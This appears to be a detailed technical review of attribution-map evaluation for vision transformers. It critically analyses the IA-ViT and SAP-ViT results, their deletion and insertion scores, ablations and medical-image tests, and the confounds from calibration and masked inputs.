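Qiang and colleagues tested IA-ViT on four collections of pictures. CIFAR10 (10,000 test pictures) and STL10 (8,000) each contain ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Dog&Cat (5,000) and CelebA (3,000) each have two labels. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task was to predict hair colour. They enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Since a CIFAR10 picture is originally 32 by 32, each of its 196 patches covers only about five original pixels. They also trained an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) on the same data for comparison.

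### Accuracy, and how often the two heads agree

| Dataset | Ordinary ViT | IA-ViT predictor | IA-ViT interpreter | Possible disagreement between predictor and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.93% | 97.51% | 97.24% | 0.27% to 5.25% |
| STL10 | 99.31% | 97.73% | 95.42% | 2.31% to 6.85% |
| Dog&Cat | 99.72% | 98.82% | 97.76% | 1.06% to 3.42% |
| CelebA | 96.87% | 96.16% | 96.09% | 0.07% to 7.75% |

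The three accuracy columns come from Qiang and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them. They report that the predictor's accuracy is on average 1.16% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary ViT's, and see no substantial loss. The drop looks larger when measured by the number of mistakes. On Dog&Cat, the ordinary ViT gets 14 pictures wrong and IA-ViT's predictor gets 59. On STL10, mistakes rise from about 55 to about 182. On CelebA, they rise by less than a quarter.

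These accuracies compare each head with the correct labels. Qiang and colleagues do not report how often the two heads' outputs agree, and the accuracies only limit the possible range.

On Dog&Cat, the predictor misclassifies 59 pictures and the interpreter 112. With two labels, the heads disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the interpreter's mistakes include all 59 of the predictor's, the heads disagree on the remaining 53 pictures, or 1.06%. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 171 pictures, or 3.42%. Output agreement is therefore between 96.58% and 98.94%. Both figures are high, but the interpreter repeats all of the predictor's mistakes at 98.94% and none of them at 96.58%. The same limits hold for ten labels, because two heads that are both right cannot disagree.

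The mistakes matter more than the total because the correct label already explains most of the agreement. Any good classifier would answer "dog" to a clear picture of a dog, as both heads do. The ordinary ViT was not trained to copy IA-ViT's predictor, but since the two make only 14 and 59 mistakes, they must agree on at least 98.54% of the pictures. The interpreter, which was trained to copy the predictor, cannot agree with it much more often than that and may agree less often.

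When the predictor is wrong, as it is on 59 images, the interpreter can't match it by choosing the correct label. An interpreter whose mistakes were unrelated to the predictor's would repeat one or two of the 59. If it repeated 40, the mistakes would have to be related, but the cause could still be the shared feature extractor or photographs that would fool almost any classifier, so it would also help to know how many of the 59 the ordinary ViT gets wrong. CIFAR10 and STL10 allow a stricter test because each picture has nine possible wrong labels, and a good copy should choose the same one as the predictor. Even then, a repeated mistake would only make shared evidence more likely, since two heads can call a cat a dog for different reasons.

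Researchers who extract simplified models have run into this problem before. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, looks inside vision transformers for circuits, small sets of components that reproduce the model's decisions about one label. Zhang trains each circuit on the model's decisions and not on the correct labels, since labels would reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. IA-ViT's copying loss follows the same principle. Zhang then measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

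κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa would not help much on Dog&Cat, because it corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from both classifiers being accurate. If dogs and cats are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and κ ranges from 0.93 if the predictor and interpreter share no mistakes to 0.98 if they share as many as possible.

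### Scores for the attribution maps

Qiang and colleagues computed deletion and insertion scores for the maps, using both black and a blurred copy of the picture to fill in missing pixels, and averaged the results. The 2023 version compares IA-ViT with Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and AttGrads, which uses gradients, a measure of how much the output changes with small changes in the attention weights. The 2025 version compares it with four methods, including AGCAM, which also combines attention with gradients.

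| Dataset | IA-ViT deletion | IA-ViT insertion | IA-ViT gap | Rollout gap | AttGrads gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.248 | 0.708 | 0.460 | 0.232 | 0.255 |
| STL10 | 0.325 | 0.644 | 0.318 | 0.209 | 0.142 |
| Dog&Cat | 0.623 | 0.878 | 0.255 | 0.154 | 0.057 |
| CelebA | 0.598 | 0.872 | 0.274 | 0.102 | 0.059 |

IA-ViT beats Rollout and AttGrads on both scores on all four datasets, mostly by a wide margin. The gaps are smaller on the last two partly because those tasks have only two labels. A two-label classifier with no information about the image should still give "dog" a probability of about 0.5, so the deletion score can fall much less than it can with ten labels.

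AGCAM is a stronger baseline. On Dog&Cat its insertion-deletion gap is 0.258, compared with 0.255 for IA-ViT. The difference is too small to call AGCAM better, but AGCAM needs no interpreter and no special training. It also did well in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which scores maps by removing patches in order of importance and in the reverse order, then subtracting the areas under the two curves. This score is the same as the insertion-deletion gap, because removing the least important patches first produces the insertion curve in reverse. On two-class images from the VOC collection, the gap was 0.427 for AGCAM and 0.148 for Rollout. Rollout was the weakest of the four methods tested there, so beating it is not much of an achievement.

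The 2023 version also leaves open whether the probabilities in IA-ViT's curves come from the predictor, as they should, or from the interpreter.

### What happens without the copying loss

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Qiang and colleagues trained IA-ViT without the attention regulariser (the loss that pulls the interpreter's attention maps towards the extractor's) and then without the copying loss. On Dog&Cat they got these results:

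| Training | Interpreter's accuracy | Insertion-deletion gap |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 97.76% | 0.255 |
| Without the attention regulariser | 99.62% | 0.113 |
| Without the copying loss | about chance | 0.129 |

Copying the predictor's answers does not seem to be what makes the map good. Removing the regulariser (second row) reduces the interpreter's mistakes from 112 to 19 but cuts the gap by more than half. Removing the copying loss (third row) leaves an interpreter that cannot tell dogs from cats and agrees with the predictor on about half the pictures, yet its map scores a little higher than the map from the interpreter trained without the regulariser.

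This is possible because, without the copying loss, the regulariser still trains the queries and keys that produce the attention map. The interpreter can then learn where the class token usually attends without learning what any patch means.

It may have learned something even simpler, such as marking the middle of the image. Most photographs of pets have the animal near the middle, so a map that always marked the middle would probably get a positive gap. Scoring such a map, which does not depend on the network, would be a useful control. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, included two such controls, a random ranking and a filter that marks edges, and found that several popular methods were no better than the random ranking.

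Adding the copying loss to the regulariser raises the gap from 0.129 to 0.255, which supports Qiang and colleagues' claim that the two losses work best together. But copying alone gives 0.113, less than the 0.154 they report for Rollout on the ordinary ViT, so an interpreter can reproduce the predictor's answers almost perfectly and still produce a rather poor map.

The experiment also cannot show that the improvement comes from copying the predictor rather than from learning to classify. The copying loss teaches the interpreter to classify, and attending to the animal helps with classification. Training the interpreter on the correct labels instead, while keeping the regulariser, would separate the two effects. If the gap stayed at 0.255, learning the task would be enough to produce the improvement without copying the predictor.

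On CelebA, the other two-label task, the interpreter's accuracy also drops to chance without the copying loss. But at least on Dog&Cat, accuracy is a poor indicator of the quality of the interpreter's map.

### Comparing maps made for different networks

Qiang and colleagues scored the interpreter's map on IA-ViT, but computed and scored the rival maps on the ordinary ViT. Each score therefore depends on both the quality of the map and how the network's confidence falls as pixels are removed. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) argue that such scores cannot compare maps across networks, because a change in a network's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) can shift them.

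For example, a network might classify an image of four patches as "dog" or "cat". The patches add 2, 1, 1 and 0 to its margin, which is the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". A margin m gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so with all four patches present the margin is 4 and the probability is 0.982. A second network has all its margins halved. It gives the same answers for the same reasons but with less confidence, and its probability for the complete image is 0.881. The same map, which ranks the patches perfectly for both networks, can then be scored on each.

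| Network | Deletion | Insertion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.713 | 0.889 | 0.176 |
| Margins halved | 0.636 | 0.780 | 0.144 |

The deletion score improves, the insertion score gets worse, and the gap shrinks by almost a fifth, although the map is equally correct in both cases.

Zhang found the same kind of shift in real vision transformers. After pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero, the attribution maps had lower deletion scores, normally a sign of better maps. But the pruned networks also lost confidence faster when pixels were removed in random order. Zhang therefore compares each map with a random order on the same picture, and divides the insertion score by the network's confidence in the intact picture. Further training without pruning changed the attribution scores about as much as pruning did. IA-ViT is also trained differently from the ordinary ViT,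 with extra losses that reshape the extractor, so some of its lead may not come from its maps.

The ablation has the same problem, because every row is a newly trained network. The drop from 0.255 to 0.113 is large enough that a change in confidence alone may not explain it, but the difference between 0.113 and 0.129 is too small to mean much. It is safer to conclude that the two incomplete systems have about equally good maps, even though one interpreter is nearly perfect and the other performs at chance.

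A fairer comparison would compute Rollout and AGCAM maps for IA-ViT's own predictor and score them, along with the interpreter's map, on that predictor. This would be easy, because IA-ViT contains a complete vision transformer. The comparison should also include the class token's attention in the last layer, which the regulariser uses as its target. If that raw attention scored as well as the interpreter's map, there would be little reason to have the interpreter.

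### Masked pictures are unlike training pictures

Deletion and insertion scores have another weakness, which would remain even if every map came from the same network. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may drop because evidence was removed or just because the image is unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They used a ResNet-50, an older standard image classifier, with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for a label, but the original network could not use it.

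ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. A test of the method used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

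Retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining, and the new network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If two regions carry the same information, removing one of them changes little. Hesse and colleagues add that the mask itself can reveal the label, because a network can learn to recognise a dog from the shape of the removed region. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, as every point on the curve needs another full training run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) nevertheless counts it among the more defensible tests, because it controls for the change in the data.

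Hesse and colleagues propose a procedure that needs less computation and would also suit a comparison between IA-ViT and an ordinary ViT. They briefly train each network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out, so that a missing patch is no longer outside its training data. Then they blank one patch at a time and record how far the score for the label drops. They evaluate the map by the rank correlation between these drops and the importance it gives to each patch. Making a network more or less confident doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't change the correlation.

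They also report figures for ViT-B/16, the architecture IA-ViT is built on. Its accuracy was 81.43% on intact ImageNet pictures and 57.92% with the most damaging patch blanked. The extra training raised accuracy on the damaged pictures to 64.55%, so some of the original drop came from unfamiliarity with blank patches. ResNet-50 improved more, from 41.94% to 53.97%, so vision transformers may suffer less from this problem, at least when only one patch is missing.

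### How far the insertion-deletion gap helps

Qiang and colleagues acknowledge the masking problem and cite Hooker and colleagues on it. To address it, they also report the insertion-deletion gap, arguing that subtracting one score from the other reduces the influence of the strange images that masking produces.

The difference between the deletion and insertion scores has some advantages over the separate scores. If blanking any part of a picture lowers the network's confidence by an amount that depends only on how much is missing, both scores fall equally and their difference stays the same. A random ranking also has an expected difference of zero if both tests use the same fill-in, because a picture with a random half removed is the same kind of picture as one with a random half restored. The separate scores have no such natural zero point.

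Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, provide evidence for this approach. In the separate tests, integrated gradients ranked first or last among three attribution methods, depending on the fill-in and on whether they removed the most or the least important parts first. When they combined the two orders into the gap, the rankings were consistent across 40 ways of masking a picture.

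Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, repeated the test with other fill-ins and got a different result. They scored 14,000 explanations from 12 methods with ten fill-ins, and the ranking by gap changed with the fill-in as much as the rankings by deletion or insertion did. They think Blücher and colleagues missed this because the fill-ins in the earlier test left too much information in the picture. They also found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from pictures that the network treats as far from its training data. They tested the gap on a ResNet, but when they scored maps for a vision transformer, the deletion rankings were again unreliable and the insertion rankings somewhat unstable.

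The disagreement is partly about which ways of removing pixels are reasonable. Picard and colleagues show that no single pixel ranking is best for all of them, even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. The best ranking depends on each pixel's weight times its value if removed pixels are set to zero, but on the weights alone if removal means adding random noise. IA-ViT's scores average over black and blurred pixels, which is better than using only one, but the methods might rank differently under a third option.

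So the gap removes the part of the masking effect that is the same for every map, but not effects that depend on the shape of the masked region. That shape differs between a compact map like IA-ViT's and a scattered one like Rollout's. The gap also does not make scores comparable across networks, since it changed in the example with halved margins. IA-ViT's lead of 0.2 or more over Rollout and AttGrads on CIFAR10 is large enough that better maps are plausibly part of the reason. Its near tie with AGCAM on Dog&Cat does not support ranking either method above the other.

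### The fairness result

Qiang and colleagues also tested whether IA-ViT treats men and women more equally when it predicts hair colour on CelebA. They report two differences between the groups, both in percentage points. The first, which they call demographic parity, is the difference in true-positive rates, the share of people with a given hair colour whom the classifier correctly identifies. (The term usually means equal rates of positive predictions, correct or not.) The second, equality of odds, is the average of that difference and the difference in false-positive rates.

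| Measure | Ordinary ViT | IA-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.89% | 96.59% |
| Difference in true-positive rates | 12.95 | 9.81 |
| Equality of odds | 8.69 | 5.76 |

Their formula implies that the difference in false-positive rates was 4.43 points for the ordinary ViT and 1.71 for IA-ViT. Both kinds of error were more equal with IA-ViT, though its accuracy was slightly lower. Qiang and colleagues conclude that IA-ViT's training extracts "real" features rather than spurious ones.

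They support this by comparing maps. IA-ViT's map marks the hair, while Rollout's maps for the ordinary ViT spread to other parts of the face, which they take as a sign that the ordinary ViT relies on features related to gender. But they also use deletion and insertion scores to argue that Rollout is not very faithful to the ordinary ViT. If they are right, Rollout's maps are weak evidence about what the ordinary ViT learned.

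The error rates do not depend on any map, and they suggest that the extra losses improved the predictor in this respect. But they only measure the predictor's answers, and a predictor can become fairer while the interpreter's map misrepresents how the predictor decides. One could check whether the predictor uses hair by altering the hair in the photographs, leaving the face unchanged, and recording the predictor's output.

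### What reviews have made of the results

Wan and colleagues call built-in designs "active interpretability" and say they make recognition inherently transparent. IA-ViT fits this description only in part, because its readable attention layer is outside the predictor.

In their 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap present IA-ViT as an architectural solution to the limits of explaining models after training. They write that it "significantly outperforms post-hoc methods" in deletion and insertion scores, citing CIFAR10 and CelebA as examples. The passage has no caveat about the different networks or the masked pictures, and it leaves out AGCAM's result on Dog&Cat. Shortly before, they explain that Rollout often fails on vision transformers because it ignores the connections that bypass the attention layers and produces noisy maps that are the same for every label. Outperforming Rollout is therefore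 weak evidence that IA-ViT outperforms post-hoc methods in general.

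## A test by other researchers: IA-ViT and SAP-ViT on medical images

Zhang and colleagues published an outside test of IA-ViT, which they used as a comparison for their own SAP-ViT (Self-Attributing Patch Vision Transformer). They trained both models and an ordinary vision transformer on four public collections of medical images:

- 7,023 brain MRI scans with four labels, three of them types of tumour
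- 21,165 chest X-rays with four labels, one of them COVID
- 5,856 chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia
- 780 breast ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant

They also explained the ordinary transformer with four existing methods. Two of these, Rollout and LIME, appeared above. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the network's internal activations, and SHAP, like LIME, tests altered copies of the image. The table gives the insertion-deletion gap for each method.

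| Method | Brain MRI | COVID X-ray | Pneumonia X-ray | Breast ultrasound | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA-ViT | −0.007 ± 0.013 | 0.014 ± 0.031 | −0.003 ± 0.047 | 0.004 ± 0.027 | 0.002 |
| SHAP | 0.089 ± 0.010 | 0.068 ± 0.021 | 0.076 ± 0.028 | −0.013 ± 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.117 ± 0.039 | 0.055 ± 0.049 | 0.187 ± 0.049 | 0.163 ± 0.051 | 0.131 |
| Rollout | 0.183 ± 0.022 | 0.143 ± 0.044 | 0.136 ± 0.017 | 0.067 ± 0.014 | 0.132 |
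| LIME | 0.138 ± 0.030 | 0.121 ± 0.047 | 0.248 ± 0.066 | 0.066 ± 0.048 | 0.143 |
| SAP-ViT | 0.333 ± 0.022 | 0.228 ± 0.035 | 0.130 ± 0.024 | 0.171 ± 0.012 | 0.216 |

The ± figures are presumably the spread over repeated training runs, though Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of runs. On every dataset, IA-ViT's gap differs from zero by no more than its spread. A random map would also have a gap of about zero. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), a paper about another trained interpreter, reports an insertion score of 0.9231 and a deletion score of 0.9229 for random maps of photographs. In IA-ViT's original tests, the gap was between 0.255 and 0.460.

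IA-ViT had the lowest, and so the worst, insertion scores of the six methods on pneumonia (0.577) and breast ultrasound (0.412). It also had the lowest deletion scores on both (0.580 and 0.408), which alone would have made it look like the best method, since a lower deletion score is better. Both scores were low because the model's probabilities were low regardless of the order in which pixels were added or removed.

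### Whether IA-ViT had learned the tasks

| Dataset | IA-ViT accuracy | Ordinary transformer | SAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.905 ± 0.020 | 0.973 ± 0.008 | 0.993 ± 0.003 |
| COVID X-ray | 0.658 ± 0.066 | 0.929 ± 0.006 | 0.955 ± 0.003 |
| Pneumonia X-ray | 0.713 ± 0.067 | 0.888 ± 0.025 | 0.909 ± 0.019 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.559 ± 0.006 | 0.780 ± 0.074 | 0.878 ± 0.019 |

On breast ultrasound, IA-ViT seems to have learned almost nothing. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023) examined this image collection in *Letter to the Editor* and counted 437 benign images among the 780, or 56.0%. If the test images have the same mix, a classifier that always answers "benign" would be about as accurate as IA-ViT. It would recognise every benign image and no others, so its sensitivity, averaged over the three labels, would be 0.333, close to IA-ViT's 0.341. When the answer is nearly always the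 same, removing pixels in any order hardly matters, so no map could do well here and the gap of 0.004 can't be used to judge the interpreter.

The X-ray results are also poor. *Transfer Learning for the Detection and Diagnosis of Types of Pneumonia* lists 1,583 normal images in the pneumonia set, and the other 73.0% show pneumonia. Always answering "pneumonia" would therefore give an accuracy of 0.730, higher than IA-ViT's 0.713. IA-ViT's average sensitivity was 0.644, above the 0.5 that a constant answer gets, so at least some of the runs learned something. On the COVID set, IA-ViT did better than a constant answer but was 27 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary transformer.

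The images can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary transformer learned to classify them. In the original tests, IA-ViT's extra parts reduced accuracy by only 1.16% on average, so a drop of 22 points on ultrasound suggests that something went wrong in training. The starting weights may be a cause. Qiang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k. SAP-ViT also has a pretrained encoder, but Zhang and colleagues don't say what weights IA-ViT started from, and 780 images are far too few to train a vision transformer from scratch. The loss weights may also be a cause. The IA-ViT paper describes β, which balances the losses, only as a number between 0 and 1, so anyone working from the paper has to choose a value.

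Brain MRI is the most informative case. IA-ViT was right on 90.5% of the scans, so its answers clearly depended on the images, yet its map did no better than a random one. This is evidence against the interpreter, but it does not show why the interpreter failed, because Zhang and colleagues report neither its accuracy nor how often it agreed with the predictor. The interpreter may never have learned to copy the predictor, or it may have copied the answers well while marking the wrong patches, which would be agreement without faithfulness.

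The researchers who tested IA-ViT were also proposing a rival model, SAP-ViT. That does not make their numbers wrong, but researchers usually put more work into tuning their own model than a baseline, and the code and settings released with this study are for SAP-ViT.

### What a fair repeat would need

A fair repeat of the test should first reproduce IA-ViT's published results on CIFAR10. If an implementation cannot do that, its failure on medical scans is weak evidence against IA-ViT. The repeat should then start all the models from the same pretrained weights, tune them with equal effort, and compare their maps only once IA-ViT's predictor is nearly as accurate as the ordinary transformer. It should also report how well the interpreter agrees with the predictor, especially when the predictor is wrong.

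For a fair comparison, the maps must also explain the same network, but the rival maps again explain the ordinary transformer rather than IA-ViT. A repeat of the test should compute and score Rollout, Grad-CAM and a random map on IA-ViT's own predictor.

Zhang and colleagues do not say what they filled removed pixels with. Picard and colleagues argue that an image made only of the fill-in should leave all labels about equally likely, but found that a network confidently chose a label for most of the fill-ins they checked. Black is a doubtful choice for MRI in particular. The background of a scan is normally black already, so "removing" it changes nothing, and a black square inside the brain might look like an abnormality.

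Two of the collections also have problems. Pawłowska and colleagues found that 155 of the ultrasound images are copies of others, so a random split can put the same picture in both the training and the test set. Measurement marks, some of which point at the tumour, appear on 127 benign or malignant images but on no normal ones, so a network could learn to look for the marks.

The COVID collection has a similar weakness. According to *Detection of COVID-19 using edge devices by a light-weight convolutional neural network*, 2,473 of its 3,616 COVID images come from one dataset, PadChest, while 8,851 of its 10,192 normal images come from the Radiological Society of North America. A network that recognized the source of each image would get many labels right. A faithful map would then mark the features that identified the source, and a doctor would probably think the map was broken. Zhang and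 colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure faithfulness to the model, not medical correctness.

### How SAP-ViT builds the explanation into the prediction

SAP-ViT has no interpreter. It keeps the transformer's layers, including the class token, but ignores the final class token and classifies from the final patch tokens. The prediction takes four steps:

1. A small network gives each final patch token eᵢ a score rᵢ.
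2. Softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ.
3. The model adds up the tokens, each multiplied by its weight, to get one vector for the image.
4. A linear head turns this vector into label scores.

Because the last two steps only multiply and add, the score for label c splits into one term per patch:

score_c = b_c + Σᵢ αᵢ (w_c · eᵢ)

Suppose a brain scan has three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their tokens are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 4). The head's coefficients are (2, −1) for "tumour" and (−1, 1) for "no tumour", and both constants are zero.

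| Patch | Weight | Contribution to "tumour" | Contribution to "no tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 × 3 = 1.995 | 0.665 × (−1) = −0.665 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.245 × 1 = 0.245 | 0.245 × 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.090 × (−4) = −0.360 | 0.090 × 4 = 0.360 |
| Total | 1 | 1.880 | −0.305 |

The model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.90. Patch 1 supplies nearly all the support, while patch 3 counts against it. The model added these patch contributions to reach its answer, so there is no need to check whether a second model used the same evidence. However, SAP-ViT can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital with a working classifier would have to replace that classifier to get these explanations.

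The contributions still don't show exactly what would happen without a patch. Removing token 3 would raise the "tumour" score to 2.462, because softmax would share out its weight between the other two tokens. Subtracting token 3's contribution of −0.360 from the sum gives 2.240 instead. The decomposition also doesn't explain why the scoring network gave the most weight to patch 1.

Training adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, to the classification loss. With 196 equal weights the entropy is 5.28. It falls to 2.30 when ten patches share the weight equally, and to zero when one patch has all of it. The penalty therefore favours predictions that are easier to read because they use few patches.

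### Why token mixing gets in the way

The decomposition is exact for the final tokens, but a doctor wants to know about regions of the scan. In the example, patch 1 could show the edge of the skull and patch 2 the tumour. If the attention layers had copied information about the tumour into token 1, the table would be the same, and a map of the contributions would mark the skull.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested how much information a single token can hold. They applied ViT-B/16's linear classification head, which normally takes the class token, to one final patch token at a time, without retraining. On average, a single patch token gave the right label for 75.75% of ImageNet validation images, against 84.20% for the class token. Researchers disagree about how far information mixes across tokens in standard vision transformers. But SAP-ViT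 classifies from a weighted average of patch tokens, and *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that tokens correspond less clearly to their own locations in networks trained on a plain average. In the top layers of those networks, classifying from one token worked about as well as classifying from all of them pooled.

The entropy penalty might make this worse. If a network can use only a few tokens in the final sum, training would favor collecting evidence from the whole image in those tokens first. The weights would then be concentrated on a few tokens even if the evidence was spread across the image.

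### The back-mapping module

Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and train a separate module to trace each influential token back to the input, after freezing the classifier. For patch k, the module receives the token that entered the first layer, e₀ᵏ, and the one that left the last layer, eₙᵏ. An encoder compresses the pair into a context vector. A decoder then tries to rebuild eₙᵏ from the context vector and e₀ᵏ. Since the decoder gets the original patch for free, the context vector should need to hold only what came from elsewhere. (This design is a conditional variational autoencoder, which also penalises the context vector for carrying more information than necessary.)

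The next step is to find out which patches the context came from, by comparing the context vector with every input token. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. But the encoder is free to use any coordinates, so a direct comparison would be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a projection, g, which converts the context vector μₖ into the coordinates of the input tokens, and train it with an alignment loss:

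L_align = 1 − cos(g(μₖ), e₀ᵏ)

The target is the patch's own input token, which conflicts with the module's purpose of finding the *other* patches that contributed.

Suppose that the input tokens are (1, 0) for the skull edge in patch 1, (0, 1) for the tumour in patch 2 and (0.8, 0.6) for another piece of skull in patch 3, and that all the context in token 1 came from the tumour. A correct estimate points along (0, 1). Its match scores for the three patches are 0, 1 and 0.6, and its alignment loss is 1. An estimate of (1, 0) has a loss of zero, but its match scores are 1, 0 and 0.8, so it marks both pieces of skull and misses the tumour.

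This could happen even though the decoder still needs real context, because the encoder receives e₀ᵏ as an input and can put a faint copy of it beside the context. The cosine ignores length, so even a very faint copy would be enough, and the penalty on extra information would be tiny. If g then read only that copy, both losses could be low while the match scores held no context. Work on language models suggests that the original token would be easy to identify even if it were not supplied directly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated from gradients that a token's own input made up a median of only 10.7% of the contributions to it after the last layer of the language model BERT. Yet a linear conversion followed by a search for the nearest input token identified the right one 93% of the time.

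So the alignment loss can defeat the purpose of back-mapping, but it is not known whether it does so in the trained model. Researchers could test this by blanking one input patch at a time and measuring how much each final token changes. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an approximate association, not a causal account.

The final map adds up the match scores of the K tokens with the largest weights and does not use the exact contributions. With K = 2 in the worked example, it would include patch 2, which adds 0.245 to the "tumour" score, and leave out patch 3, which subtracts 0.360.

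### What the ablations and the pneumonia set add

Zhang and colleagues removed the entropy penalty and the alignment loss in turn and measured the gap again.

| Dataset | Full SAP-ViT | Without entropy penalty | Without alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.333 ± 0.022 | −0.060 ± 0.058 | 0.087 ± 0.158 |
| COVID X-ray | 0.228 ± 0.035 | 0.039 ± 0.113 | 0.202 ± 0.044 |
| Pneumonia X-ray | 0.130 ± 0.024 | 0.054 ± 0.022 | 0.106 ± 0.044 |
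| Breast ultrasound | 0.171 ± 0.012 | 0.103 ± 0.031 | 0.161 ± 0.025 |

Removing the entropy penalty causes the largest drop on every dataset, but it also changes the classifier, so some of the drop may not come from the map. Removing the alignment loss makes a large difference only on brain MRI, where the results without it vary widely. On the other three datasets, the gap without the alignment loss is still 82% to 94% as large. This is surprising because no other loss trains g or puts the context vector into the coordinates of the input tokens. Without the alignment loss, the match scores are nearly meaningless, which should have ruined the map if it depended mainly on them.

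The missing experiment would omit back-mapping and draw each token's weight, or its exact contribution, at the token's own position. If this simpler map scored just as well, the back-mapping module would be unnecessary.

SAP-ViT's lead over the other methods also comes entirely from its insertion scores. It doesn't have the lowest deletion score on any of the four datasets. On brain MRI, its deletion score is 0.400 against Rollout's 0.371, while its insertion score is 0.733 against 0.554. SAP-ViT is a different network from the one Rollout explains, so part of that lead may reflect how quickly SAP-ViT's confidence recovers as pixels return. On breast ultrasound, its gap is barely above Grad-CAM's.

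On pneumonia, SAP-ViT came fourth, behind LIME, Grad-CAM and, narrowly, Rollout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that signs of pneumonia are spread over the lungs, so a model that prefers a few patches misses some of them. To check this, they measured how evenly texture is distributed in up to 500 images from each set, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The pneumonia images had the highest value, 0.953, but the COVID X-rays, on which SAP-ViT had the largest gap of all the methods, had 0.949. They call this analysis "complementary rather than conclusive", and a difference of 0.004 is too small to explain why SAP-ViT came first on the COVID X-rays but fourth on pneumonia.

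## Whether patch tokens hold the evidence where it appears in the image

IA-ViT's map shows each patch token's attention weight over the square of the image where that token started. For the map to explain a prediction, the token must hold information about the label that came from that square. Qiang and colleagues found that patch tokens and the class token usually yield the same top prediction, which shows that patch tokens hold information about the label. But because of token mixing, that information could have come from anywhere in the image.

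### Decoding one patch at a time

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested the location of this information in dozens of trained vision transformers. Like Ghiasi and colleagues, they applied each classifier's own head to one patch token at a time, and they recorded the score for the correct label. Their pictures came with an outline of the object, so they could average the scores over the object's patches (S_obj) and over the background's (S_bg). They then calculated

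A = (number of images with S_obj > S_bg) / (number of images)

They call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between.

A depends only on which average is higher, so a slightly higher average for the object patches counts as much as a much higher one. Scores in the middle band can also hide differences between kinds of object. For example, DINOv2-L/14, from a family of models trained on unlabelled images, has an A of 63.5%, but its maps are aligned only for objects other than animals.

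An inverted map is not necessarily wrong about the model, since a predictor may really recognise cows by the grass. A measures whether the scores pick out the object a person outlined, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | A, next-to-last layer | A, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 91.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
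| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 91.9% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, sharpness-aware | 92.4% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet, DeiT recipe | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet, DeiT recipe | 90.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Pictures with captions | – | 2.0% | 14.3% |

IA-ViT's backbone is ViT-B/16. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that aims to find coefficients whose loss stays low even when they change slightly. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions and has no classification head, so Schaffer and colleagues compared its patch tokens with the text "a photo of a [label]".

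Accuracy does not predict alignment. The second and third models in the table have the same design and nearly the same accuracy, but opposite maps. The lengths of the token vectors do not explain the difference, because A for the sharpness-aware model was still 8.4% when the researchers compared only directions. Of the 25 classifiers they tested, 19 were aligned and four were inverted. All the models trained on captions were inverted.

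### Artificial images with an uninformative background

With photographs, an inverted model might really be relying on the background. Schaffer and colleagues ruled this out by training small transformers on artificial images. Each image was a 20-by-20 square of random noise with an 8-by-8 object at a random position. Only the object's pixels depended on the label, so the background could not be evidence.

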